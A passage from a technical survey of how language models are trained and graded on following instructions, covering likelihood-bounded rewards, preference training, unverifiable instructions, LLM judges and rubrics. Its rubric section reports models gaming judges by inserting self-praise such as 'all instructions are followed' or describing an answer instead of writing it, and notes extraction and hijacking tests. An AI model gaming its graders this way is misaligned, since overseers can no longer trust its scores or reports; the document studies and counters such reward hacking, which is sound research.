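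The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. For each training prompt, the reference model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. Both get a score, which is their average log-likelihood per token given only the request. The score of the constrained answer is the lower bound, and the score of the unconstrained answer is the upper bound. During training, each new response gets the same kind of score:

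- Below the lower bound, the response gets the verifier's reward and nothing more.
- Between the bounds, it gets a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided the verifier's reward is above 0.
- Above the upper bound, it gets 0, even if it meets every constraint.

(If the constrained answer happens to score higher than the unconstrained one, there is no bonus range.) The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes:

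| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Without the lower bound, the model wrote short answers that neglected the request, as it did with the verifier's reward alone. Its answers became longer and more predictable without the upper bound.

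Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 per cent, and quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of RLVR's, but CALIF reduced quality much less on prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, by 0.28 points compared with 2.05 for RLVR.

CALIF assumes that the reference model already answers the request well. Likelihood measures how typical an answer is of that model, so if the model usually gives bad answers, the likelihood bonus will favour similar ones. Yoon and colleagues also tried rewarding high ratings from an LLM judge instead of likelihood. With the stronger of two judges, Tülu 3 8B reached a quality of 5.43, against 5.23 with CALIF, but met the constraints on 26.89 per cent of prompts, against 29.78 per cent with CALIF. The judge-trained model had an advantage on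 quality because training and evaluation used the same rating prompt.

### Preference training with labels from constraints

Yang and colleagues present their criterion as an alternative to optimising over soft preferences, but they train their models on preferences. They had GPT-5-mini turn ordinary instructions into conversations, most with a conflict between messages of different rank, and used their solver to decide which instructions applied. In each conflict, the preferred response follows the higher-ranked instruction and the rejected response follows the overruled one. This produced 43,380 training examples, which they used for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and their own loss, HCAL.

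HCAL has a preference term, a "semantic" term and an optional KL penalty. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the average log-likelihoods per token of the preferred and rejected responses. The preference term is −log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ), where τ is a constant that they set to 0.1. The semantic term is −log q, where

q = e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻)).

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by e^(s⁺) gives q = σ(s⁺ − s⁻), so the semantic term is the preference term with τ = 1. Neither term measures whether a response satisfies a constraint. The solver affects training only by determining which response in each pair is preferred.

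The scores below are for rule-following when instructions conflict:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, single turn | Qwen3-4B, several turns | Llama 3.1 8B, single turn | Llama 3.1 8B, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 26.6 | 13.8 | 20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.6 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 16.1 |
| DPO | 47.6 | 36.6 | 41.9 | 38.7 |
| HCAL | 35.5 | 26.7 | 14.7 | 21.2 |

DPO gave the largest consistent gains. Supervised fine-tuning did better in one column, but it reduced Llama's score on single-turn prompts without conflicts from 79.6 to 27.0, whereas DPO left it at 76.3. HCAL barely changed any of these results. This doesn't show that its loss is worse, because Yang and colleagues started DPO from the fine-tuned model and used a learning rate five times as high as HCAL's. A fair comparison would start both from the same model and tune each learning rate separately.

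After DPO, Qwen's score under conflict fell from 25.6 to 20.3 when users tried to extract its system prompt, and from 13.1 to 9.8 when they tried to hijack the conversation. Llama's score rose in both cases.

Judging outputs by constraints is compatible with training on preferences. The constraints define which outputs comply, and the preference loss is one way to make compliant outputs more likely. After DPO, Qwen still failed more than half of the single-turn conflicts, so its outputs need checking as much as before.

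Zhang and colleagues combine verdicts and preferences in another way that also uses prompts on which every attempt fails. Their method, hindsight instruction replay, deletes the constraints that a failed response broke and treats the response as a success for the shortened instruction. In the board example, a valid JSON summary with four sentences and without the word "crisis" would count as a correct answer to the request without the sentence limit. They show that this training amounts to learning two kinds of preference. The model learns to prefer good responses to bad ones, and it learns which of two instructions a response fits better.

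Hindsight replay raised Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 29.9 to 40.5, compared with 36.9 for RLVR with the averaged reward. Across three models and seven benchmarks, it outscored the other training methods in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on FollowBench, where it scored 65.1 and DPO with GPT-5's answers scored 66.7.

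## Instructions that resist checking by a program

Verifiable rewards and pass/fail scores work only where a program can check the instruction. A program can't check soft preferences such as tone, or even some instructions that don't involve taste. For example, "Write a program that halts on every input" has an exact meaning, but no program can reliably check whether a response follows it.

The table groups these instructions by what makes them hard for a program to check. Each row gives a reasonable program check and an output that would pass it but break the instruction.

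| Obstacle | Example | Program check | Passes the check but breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition is exact but undecidable or too costly to test | "Write a program that halts on every input" | Run it on 1,000 inputs with a time limit | A program that runs for ever on an input nobody tried |
| It depends on facts outside the text | "Cite only real studies" | Look up each reference in a database of publications | A published article whose authors invented the experiment |
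| It is vague | "Keep it brief" | Set a limit of 100 words | A 95-word answer to a yes-or-no question |
| It calls for a value judgement or a comparison | "Make it persuasive" | Look for a statistic, an example and a call to action | A letter that contains all of these and convinces nobody |
| It depends on intent or context that the prompt leaves out | "Reply as I would" | Compare the wording with the user's old emails | A reply in the user's style that accepts an invitation the user would have declined |
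| It concerns how the output came about, or many outputs together | "Do not use outside knowledge" | Compare each claim with the supplied document | An answer from memory that the document happens to support |

A single instruction can be hard to check for several of these reasons. The RealInstruct dataset, introduced in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), contains constraints that real users gave to chatbots. One is "Keep the email as brief as possible". This constraint is vague, compares the email with shorter ones that might have been adequate, and depends on what the user needs to communicate.

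### Exact conditions

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Examples include halting on every input and sorting every list correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to "at most 50 lines long" because that is a property of the code, and a program can check it by counting the lines.

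Testing doesn't get round the theorem. Suppose a program subtracts 1 from a whole number until it reaches exactly 0. It stops for every starting number from 0 upwards but runs for ever from −1, and a thousand tests on positive numbers would miss this. Time limits cause the opposite error, because after ten seconds a program that needs an hour looks the same as one that will never stop.

The user can get around the theorem by asking for a proof along with the program. For a version of the countdown that rejects negative numbers, the proof would show that the number is always whole, never drops below 0 and falls by 1 at each step, so the countdown must end. Finding a proof may be hard, but if the model writes it in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm mechanically that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Whoever checks the proof should also write the statement to be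 proved, or the model could prove something easier.

This makes the instruction checkable by narrowing it. A program that always halts now fails the check if the model can't find the proof. Automated tools that search for such proofs have the same limit. If they never wrongly approve a program and always return a verdict, Rice's theorem implies that they must fail to approve some programs that always halt.

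Other conditions are decidable but take too long to test. A school might ask for an exam timetable with as few clashes as possible, where a clash means that a student has two exams in the same slot. A program can quickly count the clashes in a proposed timetable. Showing that no other timetable has fewer is harder, because there are 6⁶⁰ ways to place 60 exams in six slots, or about 5 × 10⁴⁶. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but they may still take too long. Sometimes a short argument can prove that a timetable is optimal. If it has one clash and some student takes seven exams, no timetable can have fewer, because two of that student's exams must share a slot.

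### Facts outside the text

The verifiers described so far take an output and a constraint as inputs. Those inputs aren't enough to check "cite only real studies", because compliance depends on whether the studies exist. The program needs a record of the facts as a third input, and its verdict can't be more reliable than that record.

One user in RealInstruct wanted credible sources, written by real people, with legitimate web addresses. A program that only opens each address would pass an invented title attached to a working link. Comparing the title, authors and year with the publisher's record would catch the invented title but not scientific fraud, and it would fail a genuine study that has no such record, such as an old doctoral thesis.

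Records also change over time and differ between sources. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) lists topics to avoid when writing test questions, including the endangered species in a region, because the international Red List is updated continuously, and the best-selling novels of a decade, because rankings differ. Naming a list and date makes the verdict repeatable, as long as the user accepts that list.

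Another RealInstruct user asked for text that would pass "AI detection tools". A program can run a detector, but the user didn't name one, and detectors can disagree about the same text.

### Vague instructions

An email of ten words is brief. Adding one word to a brief email doesn't stop it being brief. If B(n) means that an email of n words is brief, these two statements lead to an absurd conclusion:

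B(10)

B(n) → B(n + 1) for every n

Therefore B(10,000)

This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the ancient version concerns how many grains make one. The reasoning is valid, so one of the premises must be false, and it is surely not the first. In ordinary logic, there must then be some number n for which n words are brief and n + 1 are not. But the way people use "brief" doesn't pick out that number. A programmer who sets the limit at 100 words is stipulating a meaning for "brief", because the user's instruction gives no reason to treat emails of 100 and 101 words differently.

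Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the paradox. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think "brief" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. If they are right, the programmer's limit is a guess at that boundary, but no test could show whether the guess is correct, so somebody still has to choose a limit.

Supervaluationists think that "brief" allows many boundaries, perhaps anywhere from 40 to 200 words for an ordinary email. An email is definitely brief only if it is brief under all of them. This suggests a checker that passes emails of up to 40 words, fails those over 200 and returns "undecided" for the rest. It would make fewer arbitrary decisions, but still some, because an email of 41 words is hardly different from one of 40.

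Some vague terms have no convenient scale like word count. The guidance on test questions also rules out asking for famous paintings in a particular art movement, because experts disagree about borderline cases.

In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score some constraints by degree. An output either encloses its answer in quotation marks or doesn't, so it scores 1 or 0. For "make explanation detailed", an LLM judge can give any score from 0 to 1. One of their measures averages these scores, and another reports the share of constraints that score at least τ, a threshold the researchers set. Suppose three explanations score 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is about 0.72 regardless of τ, but all three count as detailed if τ is 0.5, and only one does if τ is 0.8.

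*SEQUOR*, the benchmark of constraints in long conversations, uses agreement between judges to filter out subjective constraints such as "Write a creative response". Three LLM judges assessed responses to 100 tasks for each constraint, and a constraint was kept only if all three gave the same verdict on at least 70 per cent of the tasks. "All responses must be snarky" passed this filter, although snarkiness surely has borderline cases.

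So the filter selects constraints that these three models apply in similar ways, whether or not the constraints have clear boundaries. Constraints also pass the filter easily when models nearly always seem to comply with them. Three judges who each marked a random 90 per cent of responses as compliant would all agree 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), which is enough to keep the constraint.

### Value judgements and comparisons

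Readers can agree that a 40-word letter is shorter than a 60-word one, so when they disagree about whether a letter is "brief", they mostly disagree about how many words to allow. They may not even agree on which of two letters is more "persuasive", because one full of figures might win over accountants but bore other readers.

A company could measure how persuasive a letter is by sending two versions to random groups of customers and counting how many sign up. The experiment is sound, but it measures the letter's effect on those customers at that time, not a property that a program could find in the text. The company also has to send the letters before it gets a result, and a letter might get more sign-ups by promising something false.

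"Write the best title" adds a further problem, because a title can't be the best on its own. The set of outputs that comply depends on the alternatives:

φ = {o : o is at least as good as every alternative o′}

A model that drafts five titles and picks one can show at most that its choice is the best of five. Somebody also has to rank them, and a group of people may have no overall favourite even if each member does. Suppose three directors rank the titles A, B and C:

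| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | A | B | C |
| Director 2 | B | C | A |
| Director 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three board members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each title loses to another by majority vote, so the board has no best title, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. A reward model trained on these votes would not reveal the paradox, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives each title a single number. The model would give all three titles the same reward, which wrongly predicts an even split in each pair.

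### What the prompt leaves out

Prompts often show what the user wants through examples, without stating it. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, calls such implied requirements "example constraints". A sample answer in Shakespearean English implies that the model should write in that style, and one in JSON implies that it should use JSON.

When a user asks for JSON that matches a few samples, a program can check the output once someone has worked out what the samples have in common. But a few samples fit many different rules. If three samples all list prices below £100 with two decimal places, the user may require the price limit, the two decimals, both or neither. More samples would eliminate some of these rules but wouldn't show which of the remaining ones the user had in mind.

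The instruction "Reply as I would" can depend on facts that appear in no document. For example, a user who is secretly about to resign would not accept a speaking engagement for next year, and no analysis of old emails would reveal that. The instruction is unusual because the user could see at a glance that an acceptance was wrong, but it would be nearly impossible for anyone else to tell.

A model can ask for the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions in software tasks, points out that even a well-aimed question has little practical value if the user can't answer it. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the model little guidance. A question about the internal state of a cache manager might ask for exactly the right fact, but typical users couldn't answer it.

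### How the output came about

A user who says "do not use outside knowledge" may want only claims that the document supports. A program can check this by testing whether the document entails each claim, though it may make errors. But a teacher who is testing whether a model can read needs the answer to come from the document, and a correct answer doesn't show where it came from. The teacher could change a date in the document and ask again. If the answer keeps the old date, the model is relying on something other than the document. This test requires a second output and covers only one fact.

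A record of how the work was done can help with checking some instructions. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of instructions to coding agents, notes that many constraints are only partly visible in the finished code. A program can often use the code to check which files the agent changed and which libraries it imported. Checking whether the agent did things in the required order, or honestly reported what it did, requires a log of its actions. A log with times is enough to check "run the tests before you edit anything". Logs are less useful for instructions about thinking. They can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it paid attention to the contents. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that relies on language models, gives "reason carefully" as an example of a request that code can't check.

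Some instructions apply to a whole series of outputs. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, "7" is a good answer, even from a model that always answers 7, because the instruction restricts the probability of each number and one answer can't show that probability. If the choice is fair, 1,000 separate conversations should produce each number about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If 7 came up 280 times, the choice was almost certainly not fair.

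If a model is asked repeatedly for a random number from 1 to 10, equal counts would not prove that it chose randomly. An application that stores its last answer could go through the numbers in order and produce each one exactly 100 times in 1,000 requests, which would be predictable. Training with a separate reward for each output doesn't teach random choice either, because a program that accepts any number from 1 to 10 gives full marks to a model that always answers 7.

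"Treat applicants the same whatever their sex" has a similar structure. Checking it requires comparing outputs for at least two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and a single pair of outputs may differ by chance.

### How common these instructions are

IFEval and IFBench can't show how often people give instructions that are hard for a program to check, because their designers deliberately left those instructions out. Pyatkin and colleagues write that many constraints people use in practice have no easily verifiable ground truth, and that excluding them can make IFBench's constraints seem contrived.

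Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of real requests to language models contain constraints. To build RealInstruct's test set, they took 302 such requests, used GPT-4 to split them into 1,055 constraints, and corrected the results by hand. Only 6.3 per cent of the constraints matched any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appeared.

This doesn't mean that programs could check only 6.3 per cent. "Must contain 10 slides" is not an IFEval type, but a program can count slides. Ferraz and colleagues also sorted the constraints by hand into 22 categories, which allow a rough estimate:

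| Can a program check it? | Categories | Share of constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Format, number of items, number of words, forbidden words, frequency of a phrase | 10% | "The response should be provided in JSON format" |
| Rarely | Tone, audience, role, emphasis, level of detail, overall length | 17% | "Communicate as Taylor Swift would" |
| It depends on the constraint | All others, including things to include or avoid | 73% | "Make sure to include points about water safety" |

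The last row mixes instructions that a program can easily check with ones that are harder to check. One string search can check "No hashtags should be used". But a search for "water" and "safety" can't reliably check whether a text makes a point about water safety, because it would pass "For your safety, drink water". Programs can therefore check at least about a tenth of what users ask for, and perhaps much more, but it is very unlikely that they can check most of it.

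People also disagreed about whether responses met these constraints. Two groups of crowd workers and the researchers labelled 982 constraints, each paired with a response. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two groups of crowd workers agreed less with each other, at 0.44 on a similar scale. Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement, but Ferraz and colleagues also blame subjective or ambiguous constraints.

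*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection, whose first version contains 11,813 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. A language model sorted the constraints in these requests into eight types. The two most common were things to include or avoid, and topics to focus on or emphasise. Both concern content, where a program that searches for words is least likely to be enough. Many of the constraints also required specialised knowledge, such as the spells in Dungeons & Dragons or the syllabus of a particular exam.

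The type of a constraint is only a rough guide to whether a program can check it. Lior and colleagues discuss "Keep the tone informal" and "Use strict iambic pentameter" together as constraints on persona and style. A program with a pronouncing dictionary could check most of the metre but would have trouble judging the tone.

Both datasets probably contain too few instructions that depend on unstated context, because the filters removed requests that didn't make sense on their own. The filters also removed requests for code, which programs can often test. Lior and colleagues kept only the 10% of requests that their classifier rated most likely to contain constraints, and the conversations date from 2023, before people routinely gave models long tasks that involve using tools.

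Programs check a much larger share of constraints in software that calls language models. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* counted 5,017 constraints on such calls and found that the surrounding program enforced 78 per cent of them. This figure is not directly comparable with the chatbot data because it includes constraints on the model's input as well as its output. Developers also have a reason to choose constraints that code can enforce, since the next part of their program has to use the model's output.

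The remaining 1,100 or so constraints appeared only as requests to the model. Code could have checked at least 268 of them, about a quarter, so the lack of a checking program doesn't show that an instruction can't be checked by one.

### Whether precision makes any instruction checkable

A soft instruction is not necessarily a badly written one. If a user means "at most 100 words" by "brief", they should say so, but it may not be possible to state every preference that precisely.

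Several kinds of instruction are exact, but a program still can't fully check them, such as "halts on every input" and "choose each number with probability 1/10". More detailed wording won't help, although the user could accept a different instruction instead. For example, a program can fully test "halts within a million steps on every whole number from 0 to 1,000" by running 1,001 cases.

Precision has more to offer when an instruction is vague or calls for a value judgement, as with "a tone suited to a company board". The company secretary, who prepares the board's papers, might replace that phrase with these rules:

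- No contractions, exclamation marks or emoji.
- No "I" or "you".
- No sentence longer than 25 words.
- No words from a list that includes "amazing" and "disastrous".

Under the rules, a draft gets the same verdict every time the program checks it, and writers can see in advance what will pass. A developer can also use the rules as a training reward. A director who dislikes the results can change a specific rule.

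But the rules ask for something different from the original instruction. Consider this summary:

> The directors ignored every warning. Sales fell 4 per cent. Their resignations are overdue.

It passes every rule, but few people would think its tone suits the directors it describes. "Sales fell 4 per cent, and we don't expect a recovery before spring" fails because it contains the contraction "don't", which most boards wouldn't mind.

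The secretary could add a rule against criticising directors, but a report on misconduct might have to criticise them. To decide whether the rule is a good one, the secretary has to look at the summaries that pass and fail it and ask whether their tone is suitable. The secretary is still judging tone, but now to choose the rules instead of to assess each summary.

That can be a very good trade, because the secretary can judge a few rules once instead of thousands of summaries. Lawyers make a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is easy to enforce but penalises a careful driver who slightly exceeds it on an empty road. A duty to drive with reasonable care fits each situation better, but someone has to decide each case.

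In principle, an exact rule could avoid the mistakes of the cruder rules above. There are finitely many texts of up to 50 words, so the rule could be a complete list of the acceptable ones. But the list would be far too long for anybody to write. Anyone who tried would have to judge the tone of each text before including it, and stipulate the answer for borderline texts.

Adding words to an instruction doesn't necessarily make it more precise either. Zhao and colleagues add "bridge" constraints to help models reconcile competing ones. For "be concise" and "provide detailed explanations", their example is to focus on key information while including "all necessary details". This may well help a model, and their method as a whole reduced violations by 39 per cent compared with ordinary prompting, but a program can't check "key" and "necessary" any more easily than "concise" and "detailed".

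### Who may choose the precise version

Making a vague instruction precise changes the request, so it matters who does it. The person who gave the instruction can replace "brief" with "at most 100 words", because the request is theirs to change. A developer can set a word limit for an application and tell its users. Benchmark designers can choose their own definition of "brief" for scoring, but their scores then measure compliance with that definition, and readers need to know it.

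Someone who writes a verifier for another person's instruction is not free to add rules to it. If the user asked for a suitable tone and the verifier rejects contractions, it enforces a rule the user never gave. Yin and colleagues found the same mistake in verifiers for agent tasks. A model that chooses the rules for its own output can also pick ones that its draft already meets. It would be better for the model to propose the rules and let the user accept or change them.

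The user may have the authority to choose but not know enough to do so. A new employee writing for the board probably doesn't know whether the directors mind contractions. The employee could ask the secretary or look at earlier board papers. If neither is possible, a list of exact rules would only make the employee's guess look more reliable than it is.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds rewards for training. It writes code for explicit requirements such as lengths, counts, formats and forbidden strings, and uses a language model to score soft, semantic requirements rather than trying to turn them into code.

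## Grading soft requirements with judges, rubrics and weights

When no program can check a requirement, evaluators usually split it into a list of yes/no questions, called a rubric or checklist, and put each question to an LLM judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for such a list: a response should be acceptable if and only if every answer is yes.

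"A tone suited to a company board" might become four questions:

1. Is the summary free of slang and jokes?
2. Does it report bad news without exaggerating it?
3. Does it avoid attacking the people it mentions?
4. Could the chair read it aloud at the meeting without changing a word?

These questions work for the two summaries that the company secretary's word rules got wrong. The summary that called the directors' resignations overdue passed those rules but fails the third question. None of the four questions excludes the summary that the rules rejected for containing "don't".

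The judge still has to use judgement, but about something narrower. Suppose a summary says that sales "slumped" by 4 per cent. Whether "slumped" exaggerates depends on how much sales usually move, so two directors could answer the second question differently, but they would at least know that they disagree about one word. The fourth question is hardly narrower, because it asks about suitability again in other words, but the list needs it to catch faults that nobody foresaw.

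*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built this way at Meta. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 questions written by the same person, who knew what the prompt meant. OpenAI's o3-mini answers the questions, and a response passes only if every answer is yes. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, averaging 77.9 per cent over three kinds of prompt. Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly answered no to 2 per cent of questions at random, a perfect model would pass only about 82 per cent of prompts with ten questions.

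### How closely judges agree with people

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested 22 judges on 842 instructions, to which 16 models had written 6,011 responses. Two annotators decided whether each response met each constraint on a checklist, and an inspector settled their disagreements. (Where an instruction came with a checking program, the program supplied the label.) The judges then answered the same questions, and so did people who had not worked on the original labels:

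| Judge | F1 on violated constraints | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The F1 score measures how well a judge finds violations. F1 for finding met constraints would be less informative, because responses met about three quarters of the constraints and a judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of several responses to the same instruction matches the ranking from the labels, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

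The judges did best on numbers and formats, which programs can often check anyway, and worst on style and on fitting a described situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. Wen and colleagues had already removed instructions with ambiguous constraints, so judges probably do worse on ordinary requests about tone than they did here.

On some rubrics, newer judge models agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with experts who had graded medical and scientific answers. The models' agreement with the experts was within the range found among experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in models, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.71 between the judge and people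 and 0.76 between people.

How closely judges agree with people depends heavily on the type of question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three rubrics with the same items, judges and people. On a rubric about the quality of answers to cultural questions, which people could verify, the judges' correlation with people reached 88 per cent of the correlation between people. On the other two rubrics, which were subjective, it reached 58 and 66 per cent.

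*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics. It is a sensible target, but a judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.49 because each score combines a shared standard with independent noise, equal in size for both raters. A judge that measured the shared standard perfectly would correlate at 0.7 with either rater, because only the rater's score would contain noise. But if the raters differ because they want different things, there may be no shared standard to measure.

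### Clearer questions and unwritten conventions

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether judges agree more on a question when it is rewritten more clearly. They used five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, found those on which the judges disagreed most, and had Opus rewrite them. Opus could also hand criteria to a program, but found none that suited the four kinds of check available.

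On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to about 0.65. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria had almost no effect, so targeting the disputed ones helped. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

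Human raters may be applying conventions that the rubric leaves out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a rubric for factual accuracy whose top level requires an answer to be "entirely accurate". Human raters gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, while one automated judge gave it to 12 of 118. In at least two cases, the raters gave the top level to answers in which LLM judges had identified errors. A judge that applies the written rule strictly will disagree with such raters, and clearer wording could increase the disagreement. For the board example, this means testing the questions on summaries that directors have already accepted or rejected.

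### Code for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines code checks and a language model judge in a training reward. Code checks the constraints on length, format and keywords, and returns 1 if the response meets them all. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, judges all the remaining constraints at once and returns 1 if the response meets them all. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

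They used this reward to train a version of Tülu 3 on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and then removed parts of it. IFEval tests only hard constraints, while CFBench covers a wide range of types:

| What the reward checks | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Hard constraints by code, soft by the judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Both by the judge | 81.7 | 70.0 |
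| Soft constraints only, by the judge | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Hard constraints only, by code | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Without the judge, the CFBench score fell from 72.0 to 59.0, worse than before training. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that training on program checks alone beat the original models on only 14 of 45 rubric-based measurements. Without code, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.2 if nothing checked the hard constraints, but only to 81.7 if the judge checked them, so a good judge was a fairly close substitute for code in training.

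Training on hard constraints alone did worse than training on soft ones, even on IFEval. This is probably because 77.7 per cent of the constraints in the training data were soft, which left little for code to check. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a similar starting model on hard constraints, using code alone to check them, and reached 85.8 on IFEval.

The quality of the judge affected results on both hard and soft constraints. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason at length, the IFEval score fell to 76.9, although code still checked the hard constraints. This is probably because the reward averages the verdicts, so a wrong verdict on tone changes the reward even when the response has the right length.

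### Checklist rewards and ordinary reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model write checklists of questions for 130,000 requests from real conversations. They gave the model several responses of varying quality to each request, and it listed the ways a response could fail and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. A judge then scored each new response 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100. If a program could also answer the question, its result counted as much as the judge's average score.

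They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO to prefer responses with a higher weighted average. For comparison, they trained it on pairs that two ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, had ranked:

| Source of the ranking | IFEval (strict) | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
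| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The claim in the paper's title holds for the first three benchmarks, which test explicit requirements. Skywork did better on the last two, which test general quality, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. In most of the categories tested, both reward models were also better than checklists at predicting which of two responses people prefer. A reward model trained on comparisons can learn that readers like a certain kind of answer, even if nobody would think to put that preference on a checklist.

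Splitting the instruction into questions helped the judge. When the same judge gave each response a single overall score, training on its rankings lowered the InFoBench score to 76.1. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the single-score method gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments from several languages. With the checklist, the judge gave them 95.2 and 0. The program that checked whether the text was in Spanish passed both.

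### How training exploits a rubric

Models can learn to get high scores from a judge without meeting the requirement. Adding a question that checks for this behavior works once someone has noticed it. In work by He and colleagues, a model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, so they added two questions to every rubric, one about such self-praise and one about whether the response was complete. Viswanathan and colleagues found models describing a response instead of writing it, and added a question about whether the text directly addressed the request.

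Mahmoud and colleagues separated two causes of the problem, errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and had their panel of three stronger models regrade its answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

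The better judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. It is much easier to list facts that an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

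*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the response, B is the judge's bias (towards long answers, for example) and ε is random error. Asking a judge 25 times and averaging reduces ε but leaves B unchanged. Training can then raise the score by increasing B.

Some newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains against a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

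### Combining the scores

When requirements hold by degrees, the natural replacement for a pass/fail criterion is to look for the best output among those that meet the hard constraints. In weighted constraint satisfaction, this is the output with the highest total

U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(o).

Here sᵢ(o) is the output's score on requirement i, from 0 to 1, and the weight wᵢ expresses how much the user cares about that requirement. This differs from the solver weights, which rank instructions by authority.

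Hard constraints should usually be left out of the weighted sum. Viswanathan and colleagues include them, which is reasonable for ranking two responses but can make the total misleading. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", their checklist gives a weight of 100 to including the word and 75 to writing a coherent, grammatical sentence. A perfect sentence without the word would score about 43 out of 100, even though it would be useless to someone who wanted an example of the word.

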